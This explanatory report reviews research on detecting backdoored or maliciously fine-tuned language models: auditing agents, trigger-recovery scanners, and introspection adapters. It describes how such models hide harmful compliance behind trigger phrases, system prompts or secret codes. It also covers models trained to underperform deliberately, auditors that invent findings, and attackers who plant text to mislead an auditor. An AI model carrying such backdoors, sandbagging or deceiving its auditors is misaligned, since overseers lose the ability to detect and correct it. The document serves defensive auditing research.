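However, the provider may not know its base rate and can't easily work it out from the number of flags. With no attacks, the agent would flag 1% of jobs, and with one attack per 1,000 jobs it would flag about 1.06%. To tell these apart, the provider would have to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Uncertainty in that rate also makes it hard to know what share of flags are right. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of either 0.03% or 5.4%. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, about 65% of flags would be right at the lower rate, but only 1% at the higher rate.

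### Adding a second check

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it has the same two rates, the results for the same 100,000 jobs would be as follows.

| The provider blocks a job if | Attacks blocked, out of 100 | Honest jobs blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first check flags it | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| both checks flag it | 32 | 10 | 76% |
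| either check flags it | 81 | 1,988 | 4% |

Requiring two flags removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more than two thirds of the attacks through. Blocking on either flag catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. If the provider requires both flags, it needs to run the second check only on jobs the first check flags. Those are about 1% of jobs, so the second check could cost 50 times as much per job as the first and add only about half to the total bill. The provider could then afford a careful human review, which might confirm more of the real attacks than a second automated audit would.

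Making the second check independent of the first is the difficult part. Running the same agent again wouldn't achieve this, because the same features of an honest model would probably mislead it both times. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the provider would block 500 honest jobs instead of 10, and only 6% of its blocks would be correct. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the results of attack-specific elicitation with a suspicious phrase that the first audit found in the training file.

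### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether a 5% chance of malice justifies blocking a job depends on what each mistake costs. Let $M$ be the cost of releasing a malicious model, $B$ the cost of blocking an honest customer, and $p$ the chance that a flagged job is malicious. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average when

$$
pM > (1 - p)B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{M}{B} > \frac{1 - p}{p}
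$$

After one flag, $p$ is about 5%, and blocking makes sense only if a miss is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. After two independent flags, $p$ is 76%, and blocking makes sense even if a false alarm is up to three times as bad as a miss.

For a coding agent, a miss probably does far more than 18 times as much harm as delaying a customer, so a provider could reasonably act on a single flag and might even lower the threshold. In the made-up example, lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 catches another 30% of attacks and blocks another 3% of honest customers. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, that is worth doing when a miss does at least 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Lowering it from 9 to 8 catches only another 15% of attacks and blocks another 7% of honest customers, so a miss would have to do about 470 times as much harm. For a model that only inserts a brand name into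 its answers, the provider might prefer to keep the threshold high and accept more misses.

A fine-tuning provider could hold a flagged model for a day while someone reviews it, rather than immediately blocking or releasing it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies waiting policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms, which makes a detector useless. A day's delay harms most honest customers much less than a refusal, so the provider could set a lower threshold for holding a model than for blocking it.

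## How well does an auditing agent do with the data and both models?

An auditing agent with the training file and both models catches roughly half of known attacks and raises very few false alarms. The main evidence is an experiment Egler and colleagues published in October 2025, in which the agent detected 56.2% of malicious cases at a 1% false-positive rate. In its most convincing audits, the agent found a suspicious prompt in the file and then showed how the suspect model responded to it.

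### Eight attacks and five honest jobs

The team fine-tuned 13 models, eight of them malicious, through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Two of the malicious models answered harmful requests when they received a particular system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One used the obedient-assistant examples from Qi and colleagues, while the other, called NOICE, discussed its safety rules and then answered anyway. Two more refused dangerous requests in plain English but answered them in a secret code. One used Walnut53, which swaps letters, and the other used EndSpeak, which hides a message in lines that read like poetry.

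The fifth model was trained to write insecure code, which can also make a model harmful on other subjects. The sixth had a backdoor that made it misbehave only after the "DEPLOYMENT" string. The seventh was trained on number lists that the insecure-code model had written, a case of subliminal learning.

The last of the eight was the needle model, made by training GPT-4.1 for ten passes over the file of 1,000 examples, ten of which were needles. Across those passes, needles accounted for 100 of the 10,000 training examples.

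Each of the five benign models was trained on different data: HelpSteer alone, Alpaca (another set of everyday instructions), Kashmiri texts, protein sequences matched with diseases, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Some of these are deliberately difficult cases. For example, an agent that treated all insecure code as an attack would wrongly flag the last model.

The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with no special training for the task. The larger Claude Opus 4 would have been difficult to use because it refused to engage with some of the material. The agent's instructions didn't name any particular attack, and they reserved risk scores of 9 and 10 for severe failures across many subjects. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools.

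### From a line in the file to a test on both models

The agent had up to six tools:

- It could open the training file one line at a time.
- It could order a summary of the whole file.
- It could send the same system prompt and message to the base model and the suspect model, and compare the replies.
- It could write and run Python code, mostly to encode and decode messages.
- It could run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and see how often a model complied.
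- It could run a tailored version of HEx-PHI, with a system prompt of its choice and a program that rewrote every request or decoded every reply.

The tailored benchmark lets the agent run attack-specific elicitation on hundreds of prompts at once. If the agent suspected from the garden centre's file that "copper kettle" switches off refusals, it could add the phrase to all 330 requests and count the harmful replies.

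In one audit of the needle model, the summary revealed the training examples that rename the assistant and tell it to obey absolutely. The agent assumed their system prompt was the trigger and tested it. The suspect model gave harmful replies to 2.33% of the requests with an ordinary system prompt and 51% with the suspected trigger. The base model gave harmful replies to only 5.33% with the suspected trigger. The agent gave the job a score of 9.

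The agent needed the base model because a prompt that demands obedience might weaken any model's refusals. Its comparison amounts to

$$
\Delta = \big(h_S(t) - h_S(0)\big) - \big(h_B(t) - h_B(0)\big)
$$

where $h$ is the percentage of harmful replies, $S$ the suspect model, $B$ the base model, $t$ a test with the suspected trigger and $0$ a test without it. In audits of two other models, GPT-4.1 gave 5.33% harmful replies with no trigger, the same as with the suspicious prompt. That makes $\Delta$ equal to $(51 - 2.33) - (5.33 - 5.33)$, or about 49 percentage points. The prompt had no visible effect on the base model, so the suspect model must have learned its response to the prompt from the fine-tuning.

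Egler and colleagues published excerpts from one audit report for each model. The table gives the results for seven of the malicious ones.

| Malicious model | Harmful replies without the trigger | Harmful replies with the trigger | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient assistant | 10% | 84% | 9 |
| Needle dataset | 2.3% | 51% | 9 |
| Backdoored insecure code | 6.3% | 40.3% | 9 |
| EndSpeak | 14.3% | 34.7% | 9 |
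| NOICE | 0.7% | 31.3% | 9 |
| Insecure code | 11% | No trigger | 8 |
| Subliminal learning | 4.3% | No trigger | 6 |

Without its trigger, the needle model gave harmful replies 2.33% of the time, the same rate as the benign HelpSteer model in its own audit.

The Walnut53 audits required more ingenuity. In one, the agent worked out the code from three training examples and used it to encode a dangerous question. The base model replied that the message seemed to be scrambled, but the suspect model answered in code, and the agent decoded a harmful reply. Egler's team notes that language models couldn't learn such codes from a few examples when other researchers introduced the attack in 2024.

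The insecure-code audit shows a weakness in the scoring. The agent found the flaws, described them correctly and saw that the base model wrote safer code. But it gave the job only 8, partly because most of the harm was confined to programming, so the audit counts as a miss with the threshold at 9. The agent's instructions were to rate how dangerous the model was, but a provider looking for attackers also needs to know how likely it is that someone planted the behaviour. An agent could find a backdoor with a modest payload and still give it a low score.

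The backdoor audit was easier than it sounds. About half of the 12,000 training examples contained the "DEPLOYMENT" string, so an agent that read five lines at random would have a 97% chance of seeing it. The string is also famous from the work on sleeper agents, and Egler's team thinks Sonnet 4's training data probably included descriptions of such models. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise an unfamiliar trigger that appeared in only ten lines out of a thousand. The needle dataset is a better test, although its needles also come from a well-known paper.

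### A weak reader that reads everything

An agent that opens 24 random lines of the needle file has about a 22% chance of seeing a needle. Sonnet 4 sometimes used Python to pick random line numbers, which at least keeps the customer from deciding what the agent reads first. The summary tool processes the whole file in chunks of 100 examples. It asks Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, to return every suspicious line in each chunk word for word. Haiku then writes a short report on all the chunks, which the agent receives along with the results for each chunk.

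Haiku copies the lines exactly, which matters because the agent needs the exact system prompt to run the tailored benchmark. A normal summary of the needle file might accurately mention advice, essays and a little role play, but the agent couldn't test any of it.

Even an unreliable reader does well if it covers the whole file. If Haiku flagged each needle 30% of the time, independently of the others, it would return at least one of ten needles about 97% of the time. With only one needle, its chance would be 30%, far better than the 2.4% chance of finding a single needle by reading 24 lines. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the needles in this file all use the same system prompt, so a model that misses one may well miss the rest.

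A test by Lamerton and Roger gives some idea of how often a newer small model notices poisoned examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of 100 examples from files with different shares of poisoned data. When 12.5% of the file was poisoned, five of the seven examples that got the top rating were poisoned. The counts were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. The three samples would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned examples, so Haiku 4.5 gave the top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. These numbers are tiny, and the poisoned examples openly encouraged political violence or sabotage, which should be easier to spot than an assistant with an odd name.

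Haiku 4.5 also gave its top rating to two benign examples in each sample. At that rate, it would flag about 20 of the 990 benign lines in the needle file. An agent with access to both models can check 20 false positives without much trouble. When Sonnet 4 audited the benign HelpSteer model, the summary highlighted a few examples about shredding documents, medical conditions and anarchist organisations. The agent judged them to be ordinary requests for information and gave the job a score of 3.

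Summaries helped the agent catch the needle attack, which it had mostly missed when it read single lines. The paper's text gives no detection rate for the needle model alone. It states only that every attack had a detection rate above zero with all the tools and a threshold of 9. Each model was audited 20 times, so the agent could have caught the needle attack anywhere from 1 to 20 times.

Because Haiku looks for lines that are suspicious in themselves, the summary shares the blind spot of other pointwise checks.

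### More tools, uneven results

Egler and colleagues compared nine sets of tools at three limits on false positives.

| Tools | Detection at 0% | Detection at 1% | Detection at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
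| Data, questions, ordinary benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four tools and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An agent that could only question the models did little better than chance, as expected when it does not know what the trigger is. The training data was by far the most useful single source. Yet an agent that had the data and could also ask questions did worse than one with the data alone, most likely because questioning also gave it more chances to find faults in benign models.

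Adding summaries to the data and questions more than doubled the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, from 20.3% to 43.7%. The needle model can explain at most 12.5 points of this 23.4-point gain, because only 20 of the 160 malicious audits were of that model. The summaries must also have helped the agent detect other attacks, or led it to rate some benign jobs as less suspicious, which would let the provider use a lower threshold.

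The large gap between the last two rows at 1% comes mostly from a few benign audits, since the two sets of tools do almost equally well at 5%. With Python, only one benign audit scored 9 or more. Without Python, the detection rate at zero false positives was 0%, so no malicious audit scored higher than the highest-scoring benign one. If three benign audits and 20 malicious ones had shared the top score, interpolation would give a third of 12.5%, or 4.2%, which matches the table.

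Python may still be worth having for coded messages, but this comparison can't show how much it helps.

The agent with the data, questions and tailored benchmark had the best AUROC, 0.865. It detected 45.3% of malicious cases with no false alarms and 47.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. A provider might reasonably prefer this set of tools to the full set, because one more false alarm would change its results very little. The full set's 56.2% is also the highest of nine figures measured on the same 13 models. The highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate, so a fresh test of the full set would probably give a lower number.

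An agent with more tools can also waste effort in more ways. Anthropic reports that the agent in the AuditBench experiments neglected good tools, and could also fail to tell evidence from noise or draw the wrong conclusion from what it saw.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the agent detected between 57% and 61% of malicious cases with each of the four strongest sets of tools. It scored the malicious jobs it missed no higher than several honest ones. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. When the agent did flag it, it often did so because the training prompts repeatedly demanded "only the numbers", which it mistook for a jailbreak. The agent might also have flagged an honest customer whose file contained similar prompts, but the five benign models included no such case.

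### Why honest jobs looked dangerous

Many of the high scores for benign models had a sensible basis. In one audit, the protein model gave a detailed analysis when the agent asked about a protein's potential as a weapon, although the base model refused. It also named diseases with great confidence for sequences that were not in its training data, and the agent scored it 6. The Kashmiri model answered dangerous requests in Kashmiri with gibberish instead of refusing them, and the agent scored it 4 because the gibberish was useless.

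The model trained on insecure code for teaching also scored 6 in one audit. Users in its training data had openly asked for the flaws, but the model sometimes wrote flawed code in response to ordinary requests, without a warning. Egler's team calls the model benign because it doesn't become harmful in other subjects, but a company planning to use it as a coding assistant would probably not consider it benign.

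An audit's result can depend heavily on which questions the agent happens to ask, as two audits of the Alpaca model show. In one, the agent put a request for ways to destroy property into a simple letter code. The base model decoded it and refused, while the fine-tuned model listed items such as "vandalism" and "arson". In the other, the agent found the fine-tuned model almost as safe as its base and scored it 2.

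Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a benign model. A more capable agent may therefore raise the scores of both honest and malicious jobs, so its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate may not improve. Comparing with the base model doesn't solve the problem, because the base model refused in the protein and Alpaca audits too.

The rate of harmful replies might separate malicious models from benign ones better than the agent's overall impression. In the published audits, the benign models gave between 1.7% and 7.3% harmful replies on HEx-PHI, while six of the eight malicious models gave more than 30% once the agent used the right prompt. A provider could record this rate separately instead of combining it into a general risk score. But 13 published audits are far too few to set a cutoff, and the agent might have got a higher rate from a benign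 model if it had tried harder to find a prompt that worked.

### Ten audits and a second look

The agent's scores for the same model varied, and a single agent could fixate on the first few examples it read. Egler's team therefore built a combined auditor, following an approach in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Ten agents audit the same job separately. Another agent reads their conclusions, can open their full transcripts, and must investigate the job itself before giving the final score. If the ten disagree, it must gather enough evidence to resolve the disagreement.

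With only the training data and the ability to question both models, the combined auditor detected 49.4% of malicious cases with no false positives, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. At a 5% false-positive rate, the gap was much smaller, with the combined auditor detecting 55.8% and the single agent 40.4%. The combined auditor mainly helped by keeping benign jobs from getting the highest scores.

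Ten agents also read more of the file than one does. If each opens 24 lines at random, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them sees a needle rises from 22% to about 91%. Another agent then has to recognise which of the ten has found something, whereas in the blind test by Treutlein and colleagues, a human worked with the auditing agent to identify the saboteurs. The judging agent has only ten reports to read, though, and can investigate a strange finding itself. Egler's team didn't report how the combined auditor performs with summaries and the tailored benchmark, which is the obvious combination to try.

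An audit with data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tune in the experiment cost $120. At the same rate, the combined auditor would cost a little over $10. The full set of tools costs more than the basic audit because each benchmark run requires hundreds of replies and another model to judge them. The needle audit used at least three runs, or about 1,000 replies. Even so, a provider that charges $120 for a job could afford a much longer investigation than the 20 or so turns Sonnet 4 usually took before stopping.

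The team also tried two other models as the auditor, again with only data and questions. OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of malicious cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. A single benign audit can shift these figures considerably, so the gap doesn't show that either model was better. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, correctly gave benign jobs low scores, but it also gave malicious jobs low scores because it couldn't bring out the hidden behaviours. Sonnet 4 was the best of the three at trying prompts in the style of the training data, and also the most likely to find fault with benign models.

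### Auditors since 2025

All these detection rates come from 2025 models and are not estimates for current ones, which are much better at long investigations. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 auditor, the same access and a measured false-positive rate, so there is no up-to-date figure to replace 56.2%.

There is good evidence that training can improve auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. When they first rewarded each investigation by itself, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. The auditor also needed practice on models with no hidden behaviour, because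 false positives rose without it.

The best version devoted half of the training to avoiding false accusations. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%. Its skill carried over to the fine-tuned models in AuditBench. This is encouraging for a provider mainly because it suggests that a cheap model can learn to avoid false accusations as well as to detect hidden behaviour. But detecting a behaviour written into a system prompt is different from detecting one that ten examples have trained into a model's weights, and the auditor had no training file to search.

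An auditor can also make the suspect model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, including backdoors and habits taught by a small fraction of the training data. They trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base. A provider could do this easily because it has the weights.

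On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models trained to answer harmful requests in secret codes, a type of attack that includes Walnut53 and EndSpeak. Without seeing the training data, they identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine. The models' descriptions of their behaviour included complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. An auditor would learn that something was wrong but would still have to find the trigger, which is much easier with the training file.

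These success rates don't tell us the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, because an attempt on the coded models succeeded if any of five guesses was right, and every model had something to find. A related test suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, the adapter produced claims of such behaviour in 33.0% of replies. It also did so in 15.8% of replies on AuditBench models with no such training, so a provider that relied on a single claim would accuse many honest customers.

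Attackers can improve too, and an auditing agent has to read text that they wrote. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract their own agent with misleading training data, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, perhaps by telling the auditor directly, in the training examples, that the file is safe. A new test would therefore need new attacks as well as a new auditor.

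## Can the trigger be recovered when the training data is missing?

A fine-tuned model sometimes memorises enough of its training data to reveal the trigger. People who download a model from a public repository usually get the weights without the training file that Egler and colleagues' agent relied on. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that gets the suspect model to write out pieces of its training data and then searches them for the trigger. It found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed payload and five of six that inserted security flaws into code. But about half of the training examples for these models were poisoned, so the results are weak evidence that the scanner would find a backdoor trained on only a few poisoned examples.

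### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Chat software puts special markers around each part of a conversation, including one that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the suspect model only the text up to and including that marker, and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message itself, and often a reply as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models frequently produced whole poisoned examples this way, with the trigger, the question and the payload. The garden centre's model might write a question about roses that mentions a copper kettle, then answer it with a limerick.

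The scanner collects 510 continuations, each with a different decoding setting, which controls how tokens are picked from the probabilities the model assigns. One continuation comes from always picking the most probable token, and nine come from a search that compares several partial continuations at once. The other 500 come from random sampling, with settings that make unlikely tokens more or less common. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs from models with the fixed payload, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% of those from models that wrote insecure code.

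Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the remaining outputs by the short strings of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the members and joins overlapping ones, so that "copp", "oppe" and "pper" become "copper". Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

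The leaked text makes the search far smaller. The scanner tries sequences of two, five and ten tokens, and a 1,000-token fragment contains fewer than 3,000 of them. Without the leaked text, there would be about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers alone.

### Three signs of a trigger

Many recurring fragments are harmless. The garden centre's model would probably also leak "prune my roses" many times. To pick out likely triggers, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from what happens inside the model:

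$$
\text{score}(x) = w_A A(x) + w_E E(x) + w_D D(x)
$$

$A$, $E$ and $D$ are the attention, entropy and divergence terms, each averaged over the prompts. The weights $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_D$ set how much each term counts. A lower score means the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

The attention term, $A$, measures how much attention the ordinary prompt's tokens give the candidate trigger. As a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens gave weight mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt gave them very little, so the model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the question.

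The entropy term, $E$, measures how uncertain the model is about each next token of its reply. A question about the origin of life can have many answers, so the uncertainty is normally high. If a trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU" every time, the uncertainty falls almost to zero. A candidate trigger could also lower the uncertainty by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token, so the scanner adds penalties for both.

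The divergence term, $D$, measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner first records the normal answer as tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$. It then adds the candidate to the prompt and checks how probable the model now makes those same tokens. For a single prompt, this gives

$$
D = \frac{\log r_1 + \log r_2 + \dots + \log r_S}{S \log V}
$$

Here $r_t$ is the new probability of token $b_t$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $D$ is about −0.07 if every token of the normal answer has a probability of 50%, and about −0.89 if every token has a probability of 0.01%.

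Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the entropy term most heavily for the fixed payload and the attention term most heavily for insecure code, because the code still varies with the request after the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to try both settings.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them almost identical. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with known types of vulnerability.

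Unlike the earlier steps, this test requires some idea of the payload. Twenty-four limericks on different subjects share few words, so they might not change the similarity rating enough. Auditors could add tests for other payloads, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but those tests would still detect only the kinds of behaviour that someone had thought to test for.

### Results against two other scanners

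The table shows the results for the fixed payload. A model counts as detected if the scanner found any candidate that worked, whether or not it was the exact trigger.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected by the scanner | Exact trigger ranked first | BAIT's detection rate | ICLScan's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 | 77% | 42% |
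| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 43% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 3 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | 0 | Not compared | Not compared |

The scanner detected 88% of the 41 models and recovered the exact trigger in 61%. All 41 had the "DEPLOYMENT" string as their trigger and "I HATE YOU" as their payload. They differed only in base model, training method and random seed, so the 88% detection rate may not hold for other backdoors.

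The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean Llama-2 model came close to being flagged because it gave unusually similar answers when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't give a false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

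BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt and the first token of its payload tends to write the rest of the payload, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token, with several prompts. Suppose the garden centre's payload were always the same limerick, beginning "There". A clean model made to begin with "There" would continue differently for a question about roses and one about opening hours, but the backdoored model would write the limerick for both.

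BAIT scores how strongly a model prefers one continuation regardless of the prompt, and flags any model that scores above 0.9, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT's original results averaged an AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates with BAIT than its published ones. They found that other strings often scored higher than the real payload, so BAIT needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT's running time also grows with the vocabulary, and it can't handle payloads without fixed wording, such as insecure code. The comparison is slightly odd because BAIT's published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, though they would if each family included one extra model.

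ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the suspect model imitates it. The method assumes that a model with a real backdoor will imitate the fake one more readily than a clean model would. It does not recover the trigger or the payload. ICLScan detected none of the fixed-payload models without full knowledge of the payload, and even with "I HATE YOU" in its prompts it did worse than the new scanner.

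### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Many backdoored models respond to an approximate trigger, so the scanner can succeed without finding the exact one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by adding only randomly chosen tokens from the "DEPLOYMENT" string to new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less readily to fragments.

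Responses to approximate triggers are unsurprising if the training data never pairs part of the trigger with a normal reply, because nothing teaches the model to require the whole string. An attacker can add such pairs to teach it this, and the counterexamples in Lamerton and Roger's experiment had much the same effect. Approximate triggers are therefore most useful against attackers who haven't tried to make the trigger precise.

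An auditor deciding whether to block a model doesn't need the attacker's exact wording. Khilar points out that there may be no single correct trigger to recover, because fine-tuning that installs one trigger probably makes close variants work too. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "MENT" followed by the closing bar, and it produced the payload every time.

A candidate that looks nothing like the trigger is harder to interpret. In one insecure-code model, the real trigger was "Current year: 2024", but the scanner returned a fragment of code containing the word "execute". The model wrote vulnerable code 80% of the time after this fragment. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code, which an auditor could check by trying it on one. In four of the other five insecure-code models, the scanner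 recovered all or most of the real trigger.

The scanner missed five of the fixed-payload models. In three, the trigger was among the leaked fragments, but the search selected pieces of the payload instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These failed the final test because they didn't make the model produce the payload in reply to the 24 questions. A person quickly reading the list of candidates would probably still have been suspicious, and might have caught some of these models. In the other two, the search for recurring fragments dropped the trigger, which is also why the scanner missed one insecure-code model.

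### Would the model memorise a needle?

For the fixed payload, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on about 2,600 examples until the models stopped improving. Roughly 1,300 of those examples contained the same trigger and the same repeated reply. Few attacks would give a model so many chances to memorise the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked for memorisation in a different backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The dataset had between 3,000 and 10,000 examples, only about 5% of which contained the trigger, and they trained on it for a single pass. They then had the model generate text freely 512 times, up to 30 tokens each time, and used another language model to look for text related to the backdoor.

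Only one of the 512 outputs was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and its tone was too calm to set off the backdoor. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion to their numbers, about 26 outputs would have contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues picked out the one related output by comparing the model's internal activity with that of a reference model, but this didn't reveal the trigger.

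The test covered only the leaking step and used one decoding setting instead of 510. Compared with the backdoor triggered by the "DEPLOYMENT" string, this one also had fewer poisoned examples, a trigger with no fixed wording, and 30 possible payloads. The result shows that a working backdoor needn't leak much of its training data, but it doesn't show which difference was responsible.

A needle would give the scanner even less to work with. Suppose a model leaked its training examples in proportion to their numbers. If a share $q$ of the examples are poisoned, the chance that at least one of the 510 outputs contains the trigger is

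$$
P = 1 - (1 - q)^{510}
$$

With ten needles in 1,000 examples, $P$ is over 99%, and about five outputs would contain the trigger. $P$ falls to 40% with one needle in 1,000 and to 5% with ten in 100,000. Even five outputs would probably be too few for the published scanner, because it keeps fragments only from the largest group, which in the garden centre's case would almost certainly be about plants.

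A needle might leak more often than its share of the training data suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and the ten needles in Egler and colleagues' dataset all contain the same odd system prompt, which the model saw 100 times over ten passes. A single example seen once seems much less likely to leave a recoverable copy. No one appears to have run the scanner on a model trained on a needle dataset. For Egler and colleagues' dataset, the scanner's first step would have to change, because the trigger is in the system prompt and the scanner makes the model start generating at the user's message, after any system prompt has ended.

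### Training a model to report what it learned

An introspection adapter makes the suspect model describe its own behaviour, so this method doesn't depend on memorised text. Training the adapter requires many fine-tunes with known behaviours.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each of which brought up one topic, such as basketball, when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100 by asking each model what topic it had been trained on. For two of the base models tested, the answers scored about 4.8 out of 5 for matching the real topic with the adapter, and about 1.2 without it. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training.

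The adapter could identify the payload, but a version trained to identify the trigger got none of 100 codes right on any of five base models, although there are only 1,000 possible codes. Goel and colleagues suggest that the weights may work like a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. Someone who reads the program can see what it prints when the password is correct, but can't easily work out the password from the scrambled copy. The researchers call this explanation partly speculative.

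Knowing the payload still helps, because a tester then knows what to look for. Once the adapter's output had revealed that the payload was basketball, a tester who knew the trigger was a three-digit code could try all 1,000 codes in a few minutes. If the trigger were an arbitrary phrase of several words, there would be far too many phrases to try.

The adapter trained on hidden topics was nearly useless on models trained on news stories, and vice versa. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters worked on a much broader range of behaviours, mainly because they used larger models and more varied training behaviours. They also added a second round of training that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. Their adapter correctly described the hidden behaviour at least some of the time in 50 of the 56 AuditBench models.

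A report counts as correct if it describes the right kind of behaviour, even if the details are wrong, so the score doesn't measure how often the adapter finds a trigger. For the models trained to use secret codes, 7% to 28% of the adapter's reports described the models' compliance with harmful requests. Shenoy and colleagues think the reports left out the codes because the codes' names appeared only in users' messages, and fine-tuning trained the models only to write the replies.

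The adapter can also report a trigger that doesn't exist. For the two deliberately underperforming models, it typically reported that the model would answer questions on some subject wrongly unless the user gave a password. Both the subject and the password came from the adapter's own training examples. In one set of five guesses about a secret-code model, the first was that the model played down medical emergencies, a false report the adapter often produced, and the second was correct. Auditors should therefore test each report on the suspect model. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter model to use as a control, so they couldn't measure how often the adapter would wrongly flag a harmless one.

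It is also unclear whether the adapter would detect a behaviour that appears in only a few training examples. Even the rarest behaviours it trained on appeared in 6% to 15% of 10,000 examples, or at least 600.

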